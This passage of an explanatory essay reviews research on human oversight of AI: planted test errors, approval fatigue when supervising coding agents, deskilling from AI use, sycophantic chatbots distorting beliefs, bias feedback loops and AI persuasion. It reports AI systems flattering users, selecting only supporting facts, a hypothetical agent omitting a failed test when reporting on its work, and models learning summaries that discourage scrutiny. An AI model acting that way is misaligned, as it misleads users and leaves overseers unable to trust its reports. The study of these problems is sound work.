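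For years, airports have used threat image projection, which many countries require, to plant pictures of guns or explosives in X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a planted image, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues found that planted targets help attention as well as motivation. In their eye-tracking experiment, adding planted targets raised the detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms. Another of their experiments suggests that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, rather than by telling people how they did. But the gain over other safeguards may be small. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

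The method fails if overseers can tell which errors are planted, because they could then save their effort for those, earn the bonuses and appear excellent while real errors got through. Airport screeners do recognise some of the inserted images. In interviews reported in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they described visual flaws in the images and weapons placed so obviously that no terrorist would have put them there. Yin and colleagues reply that recognising a planted AI error should generally require checking the output, which is the behaviour the employer wants. This reply is most convincing when the planted errors are past mistakes by the same AI, since invented errors may look different from real ones.

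However, past mistakes become outdated. The accountant's 2024 chatbot got calculations wrong, but her 2026 model misreads documents, so if her firm planted old calculation errors, it would train her to look for the wrong kind of mistake. Becker and colleagues found that when all the planted targets were of one type, people became better at finding that type but no better at finding the other. A hospital that plants only large bleeds should therefore expect no improvement at finding small ones, and it needs to collect new errors whenever it updates the software.

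### Can a worse AI produce better decisions?

In the table, the worker catches every error when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 5% of the final outputs are wrong. Researchers were studying this possibility before today's chatbots. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real score. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told those who received recommendations how accurate the AI was.

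Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its advice less often. Dell'Acqua reports that they also judged applicants more accurately. This effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. But the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that gave extra credit for confidence in correct answers, not on the number of correct decisions.

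Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters would have done best by copying it. Collins also notes that the two AIs came with different descriptions. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording might have caused the difference in results. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. His reading seems right. The experiment is decent evidence that people work less hard with a better AI, but it gives employers little reason to buy a worse one.

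Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show when a weaker AI could serve an organisation better. In a simple version of their model, an AI finds the best option with probability $E$, and a manager's own search matters only when it fails, so her effort shrinks in proportion to $1-E$. Suppose a manager working alone would succeed 80% of the time. Together they succeed with probability

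$$E + (1-E) \times 0.8\,(1-E)$$

With an AI that succeeds 50% of the time, her own success rate falls to 40%, and together they succeed 70% of the time, less than the 80% she achieves without an AI. Their combined rate returns to 80% when the AI succeeds 75% of the time, and rises to about 91% when the AI succeeds 90% of the time.

An organisation therefore does better with a weaker AI, or none, only if the available AI is mediocre, the manager wants what the organisation wants, and she works much harder when the AI is worse. If that last effect is strong enough, the organisation might even gain from an AI biased towards options she dislikes, because she would work harder to find her own. Athey and colleagues call this an antagonistic AI. In their basic model, though, the AI either finds the best option or reports nothing. Real systems also give wrong answers that look right, and a manager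 can't step in if she doesn't know the AI has failed.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and the overseer catches 60% of its errors, 4% of outputs are still wrong after review. Replacing it with an AI that is wrong less than 4% of the time leaves fewer errors, even if the overseer approves everything. Deliberately weakening the new AI therefore makes sense only if its error rate is above 4%. Planted errors can keep the overseer alert without adding real mistakes.

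### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents face both problems at once. A coding agent may ask permission for dozens or hundreds of commands a day, nearly all of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. A perfect overseer would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people reject a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of such commands early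 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose a programmer reviews 200 commands a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. On average, she sees a dangerous one every five working days, or 20 in 100 working days. If she catches 5% of them, she stops about one of those 20 and approves the other 19.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting real projects might catch more. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like Mackworth's vigilance decrement, but the figures don't rule out that testers became less careful because 50 harmless prompts had given them some reason to think dangerous ones were rare.

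Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes for a whole task. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors, but it does show that they think about plans. A plan is worth reading because it affects whether users get what they want.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This also makes each review more likely to contain an error. If each command has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a batch of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one error. A batch takes longer to review, and the review comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Irreversible actions still need approval in advance, and users are more likely to read those requests if there are few of them.

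Organisations can also watch for signs that people have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are higher. If someone misses errors planted as a test, the organisation could give them a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. For example, an employee whose manager tracks review times can leave each prompt open for a minute without reading it.

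Careless approval could also affect the AI. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they count approvals as success, a tired user's click has the same effect on training as a careful user's. Mitchell and colleagues argue that models could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. They have not observed this loop in a deployed agent, but the possibility is a reason for developers to compare approvals with independent checks before training on them.

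The problem may not fade as users get used to agents. Some people expect it to, as they got used to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan of many steps. In the incentive models, users also check less once they learn that an agent is reliable, if they gain little from checking it.

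## Whether using AI weakens or strengthens people's own skill

A programmer who stops reading her agent's commands also stops practising the skill she needs to judge them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people the tasks they can't automate, such as dealing with breakdowns, but the routine work is what keeps people in practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they seldom need. After a year of watching a machine, an expert may have become a beginner again, yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

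A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years may get worse at reading them once software does the searching, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A trainee who has always had the software may never learn to read a scan alone. Bainbridge reported a similar worry: the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and automation was "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have. An accountant may exchange one skill for another, becoming slower at sums but better at noticing when a chatbot has misread a contract.

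Researchers can show that someone has lost a skill only by testing her without AI both before and after she starts using it. They can show that AI stops people from acquiring a skill by comparing learners who have access to AI with learners who don't.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using software on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 patients on days without AI in the three months after.

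The fall is unlikely to be chance, but the study did not randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups. The later patients were younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. However, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may hurry, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took.

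*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding a contested first signal and notes that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which seems hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection isn't decisive, because advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a less careful doctor might still see them.

The doctors did nearly half of their later procedures without AI and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to spot a growth. If AI caused the fall, it more plausibly made them look less carefully on the days when it was off.

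Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they began using it. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them do worse than usual without it. But a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant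 lasting change in either group.

The two results are compatible if the loss is temporary, since the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Norwegian study also does not rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

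A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that detection without AI did not decline, though it has the same difficulty separating the effect of AI from ordinary learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but it compared only six people.

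### Learners who get answers from AI

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, a second group also had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had a version that gave hints but withheld the answer.

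Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the book-only group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. So the hints prevented the harm, but the pupils' extra success in practice did not measurably improve their exam scores.

The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have hurt pupils by teaching them mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem with the similar problem that pupils had practised. If the chatbot's mistakes were to blame, pupils should have done much worse on exam problems matching those it tended to get wrong. The researchers found little sign of this and concluded that pupils had mostly used the chatbot as a crutch. The hint-giving version's instructions also contained the correct solution, so comparing the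 two versions doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower. They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance.

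The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill programmers would most need to catch an AI's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the better learners may have been more curious. Anthropic also cautions that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict long-term skill.

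Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI that had the answers, then did three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that threshold by copying. Weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group but were dropped from the other. When a second experiment screened everyone with an unaided test first, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

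In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Some of the difference must come from the kind of person who chooses each method. People who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, while the group without access solved 77%, even though both had practised in much the same way.

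The experiment shows that people who had just been getting answers from an AI benefited less from the practice or tried less hard afterwards. They skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but the difference in the second was small enough to be chance. A quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to lose the ability to add fractions, so the results don't show that people lost skill they already had.

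### Less effort while the AI is on

Some of the most widely quoted studies measure effort rather than skill. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI in office work and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it together. That could be an exchange of skills, but a survey of self-reported effort can't show whether people have become better or worse at anything.

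In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble recalling what they had written. People who wrote less of their essays themselves would be expected to show roughly this pattern, so it doesn't establish that using ChatGPT weakened their ability to write.

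Kosmyna and colleagues base their claim of a lasting effect, which they call "cognitive debt", on a final session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and still seemed less engaged. Only 18 participants took part in that session. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

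| Study | People | Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | Unaided work before and after AI arrived | A decline, but not its cause |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | Before, during and after AI use | Lasting loss or gain, mixed with other changes over time |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Randomised | AI caused pupils to learn less in a session |
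| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Randomised | AI caused programmers to learn less from a task |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults | Randomised | AI caused worse unaided work minutes later |
| Lee and colleagues | 319 office workers | Survey | How much effort people say they make |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 essay writers | With and without ChatGPT | Brain activity during writing, and little about skill |

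The randomised experiments are short, so evidence on longer-term effects comes from studies that are not randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises one of these, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Pupils who were already losing interest may have been quicker to hand their homework to an AI, which would explain part of this pattern.

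*PAUSE* describes another long study, which covered 3.2 million exchanges between students and a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. These studies make it more likely that the classroom result lasts beyond a single afternoon, but they looked at people who were still learning, so they don't show that experts forget what they already know.

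### Why Go players improved

Professional players of the board game Go got better after machines overtook them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used such a program to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players' moves improved markedly after the programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

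Some of this gain may come from memorising the openings a program recommends. A program also scored the moves, so players who imitated programs would score well. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Still, players had to make these moves alone at the board, so they had at least learned something they could use without help.

A Go professional plays a game himself, then reviews it with an AI program that shows where he went wrong and what he should have played. He attempts every move before seeing the answer, and he gets better feedback than any earlier generation of players had. A pupil who types her homework into an AI makes no attempt of her own, so even a correct answer can't show her what she had misunderstood.

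Other results fit this explanation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help, and the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that access to AI had no reliable overall effect on later unaided performance. But the people who most often explained their own reasoning to the AI later did better than people who had never had access to it. They chose to explain their reasoning, so they may have been more thoughtful from the start.

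This explanation is harder to apply to the doctors in Poland, because on days without AI they searched for adenomas without help. But a colonoscopy doesn't show a doctor which adenomas she missed, so she could become less careful without realizing it.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

Few people mourn the ability to work out square roots by hand. Whether a loss matters depends first on how often people will have to work without the machine. Suppose AI raises detection by $g$ percentage points when it is on, its users do $d$ points worse than before when it is off, and it is off for a share $u$ of patients. Average detection still rises if

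$$(1-u)\,g > u\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u < \frac{g}{g+d}$$

In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. If the whole 6-point fall in Poland was a loss of skill, patients would still be better off on average unless AI was off for more than about 57% of them. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate the gain. In their own data, doctors with AI found adenomas in fewer patients than the same doctors had before it arrived. On that comparison, there would be no gain to offset the loss.

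An overseer needs skill even if the AI is always available, because she has to judge what it proposes. Suppose a radiologist's software is wrong on 30 of 1,000 scans, and as she gets out of practice she goes from catching 60% of its errors to catching 40%. She then misses 18 errors instead of 12. If a new scanner makes the software wrong on 150 of 1,000 scans, she misses 90 errors instead of 60. Her loss of skill adds 6 missed errors in the first case and 30 in the second, so it does more harm when the software makes more errors.

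People don't always need the skill of doing a task to judge the result. Someone who could never find the two factors of 8,633 can confirm on a calculator that 89 × 97 gives the right number. When such a quick check exists, people can safely lose the original skill. No such check exists for a brain scan. Short of waiting to see what happens to the patient, the only way to tell whether the software has missed a bleed is to read the scan or another like it. A hospital could therefore let its radiologists forget how to measure a bleed by hand, but they would still need to know how to recognise one.

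### Practising without AI

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them practice on a simulator. Operators can't use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended training them in general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. America's Federal Aviation Administration has similarly advised pilots to rely less on the autopilot, as Bastani and colleagues mention.

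Pilots seem to need practice in thinking more than in handling the controls. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks. Half an hour of steering by hand would probably do little to improve these skills if the computer still did the navigating.

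None of these studies randomly assigned working professionals to regular practice without AI, so the case for such practice rests mainly on what is known about learning. The Polish result suggests that unaided work may not be enough by itself. The radiologist who reads eight scans a day before seeing the software's result would benefit more if the hospital also told her, weeks later, which of her readings were wrong.

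People also have to stick to the practice. In early trials of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. Supervised tests can help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite competitions that ban it. Qualifying may have selected for people who used AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice.

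Another approach is to change the tool, as with the chatbot that gave only hints. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people left less of their thinking to an AI when feedback prompted them to reflect on it, though this doesn't prove that they kept their skills. Making help less convenient may also reduce reliance. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when each request cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. Outside an experiment, though, a pupil who tires of hints can switch to a chatbot that gives her the answer.

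People can't rely on their own sense of when they need practice. The Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot didn't realise that they had done worse in the exam or learned less. Those who used the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better than the others. A radiologist is no more likely to notice her skill declining, so her hospital would have to test her without the software at set intervals.

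## How AI can shift the beliefs and preferences that people decide with

A person can keep all her skills and still decide badly if the evidence she sees is one-sided. Bayes' rule gives her the right answer only if she knows how the evidence was selected. Chatbots make this problem common because many are sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train them partly on users' ratings, and users often rate agreement highly.

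### When agreement isn't evidence

Suppose a man thinks the café he wants to open has a 40% chance of lasting two years. A frank adviser would endorse 80% of plans that will succeed and 20% of plans that will fail. Her endorsement should multiply his odds by 4, which raises his estimate from 40% to 73%. If a second, independent adviser also endorsed the plan, his estimate should rise to 91%.

He instead asks a chatbot twice, in different words, and it approves both times. If it approves any plan its user seems keen on, it is as likely to approve a bad plan as a good one, so he should still put his chance of success at 40%. But if he treats the two replies as two frank opinions, he will be 91% sure of success when he signs the lease.

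Knowing about sycophancy helps him if he also knows how common it is. Let $s$ be the probability that the chatbot approves regardless of merit, and suppose that it otherwise judges as a frank adviser would. One approval then multiplies his odds by

$$\frac{s + 0.8\,(1-s)}{s + 0.2\,(1-s)}$$

If $s$ is 0.5, this comes to 1.5, and he should move only from 40% to 50%. But this chatbot criticises a plan only when it is judging frankly, so he should still give a criticism full weight, which divides his odds by 4 and takes him down to 14%.

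### Two models of false certainty

Within weeks of using a chatbot in early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and report that a support group has documented almost 300 like it. They built a model to test whether such a spiral requires bad reasoning.

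In the simulations, a user starts out 50% sure of a claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, she states an opinion picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. The chatbot has two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, making it up if necessary. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports for one side than for the other, she is 99% sure of that side.

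Half of users became 99% sure of the false answer when the chatbot was always sycophantic, compared with almost none when it was impartial. The rate was still significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If the user has come to favour the false answer, only 40% of the facts support her view, but the chatbot has two to choose from, so it can find a true one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). She assumes each fact was picked at random, so she becomes more confident in the false answer. An overseer faces the same risk if she asks a coding agent whether its work is safe and it lists five tests that passed but omits the one that failed.

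Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She was misled far less often. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Sycophantic chatbots that told only selected truths misled these users more than ones that lied, probably because selected truths look more like ordinary evidence.

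The paper's title makes the result sound worse than it is. The first user isn't an ideal reasoner in every respect, since she is wrong about her source. Probability theory limits the second user's risk. If she starts at even odds and has the right model of her source, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a very small rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. In their model, the user also has no other source of information, which fits someone like Torres, who cut ties with his family, better than someone who talks to friends and reads the news.

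Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a way of misleading people that requires neither praise nor lies. Their AI offers examples that fit whatever the user has guessed. Suppose she has seen some data $d_0$ and holds each hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She voices one guess, drawn from these beliefs, and the AI produces a new example $d_1$ as if that guess were true. She assumes that the example came from the world and updates on it. Averaged over all the guesses she might have voiced, her new beliefs equal her old ones:

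$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Such users therefore learn nothing as a group, although each one grows more certain. If the right hypothesis had a 30% chance given the first data, then after enough examples about 30% of users will be sure of it and 70% will be sure of a wrong one.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both that guess and the true rule. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points out of 100. Among those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found it, and average confidence rose by 5 points. Among those whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic, 11.8% found it, so the harm seems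 to have come from the choice of examples rather than flattery. More people in the random group quit before giving a final confidence rating, so the confidence results are less reliable than the discovery rates.

### What sycophancy does to people's decisions

Some studies of sycophancy count agreement with false statements, while others count approval of what a user has done (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured approval and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

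In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got affirmation rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

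However, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so they could measure the gap between people who heard approval and people who heard disapproval, but not how far each group moved from where it would otherwise have been. They also had no way to check who was right in the 800 quarrels.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or deciding how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some chatted with an AI while others had no AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Its advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected such advice to push people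 further apart. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic drew them together less, but didn't drive them apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and allow for it, as the café owner could if he knew $s$. A slanted adviser can still mention a fact its user had missed, and the AI made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. But few people have much pride at stake in how they split a portfolio, whereas someone describing a quarrel wants to hear that she was right. So sycophancy probably does the most harm in personal matters, where the AI also has few facts to add.

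The two studies also differ on whether market demand favors sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an approving AI to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the extra-sycophantic version less than the ordinary one, and saw no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models. Both findings can be true if people like some agreement but not too much.

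Users can partly protect themselves by not telling a chatbot their opinions, because it can't select evidence to suit a view it has no information about. The café owner would do better to describe the plan as a stranger's and ask what would make it fail.

### Small biases that grow

An AI can also amplify a bias that it learned from people. Suppose a firm's managers face pairs of equally good candidates, one man and one woman, and pick the man 55% of the time. The firm trains a model to predict their choices. If nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the model will be most accurate if it predicts the man every time. If the managers then see its recommendations and move a tenth of the way from 55% towards 100%, they will pick the man 59.5% of the time. The firm may then use those choices to train the next model.

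In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 people. Working with a biased AI made people more biased, and significantly more so than working with other people did. They attribute this both to the AI's tendency to amplify biases and to the way people perceive AI. Participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them. This makes human review a weaker safeguard against a biased model, because the reviewer may come to share the bias she is supposed to catch.

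### How often this happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic. They write that an AI can disempower someone by leaving her with false beliefs, by leading her to value judgements that are not authentically hers, or by leading her to act against her own values. A person deciding whether to support clearing a forest might wrongly believe that it is scrubland, adopt the AI's view that jobs matter more than wildlife, or send an objection drafted by the AI that doesn't say what she thinks.

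Language models rated 0.076% of the conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, and even smaller shares as having severe potential to distort values or actions. They rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having at least moderate potential for one of these three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

| Harm | Conversations with signs that it had happened | Per 100 million conversations |
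|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actions against the user's values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | None detected | – |

Rates this low are hard to measure. If the rating model wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that the model's ratings were usually within one severity level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule this out. The true rates could also be higher, because the method detects harm only when users reveal it in the same conversation, and someone who has taken on an AI's values without noticing can't report it.

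Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and outright fabrication was rare, as one would expect from Chandra and colleagues' model of the truthful flatterer. Some users told Claude they regretted sending messages it had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on those ratings would reward it for misleading people.

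### Open and covert persuasion

A sycophantic AI reinforces what people think, but companies and campaigns can also instruct an AI to change it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

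The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, more than most people could check in that time, and people were almost completely unable to tell when its claims were false. But among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

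These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to arise naturally. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the margin of error includes zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved support by 21 points.

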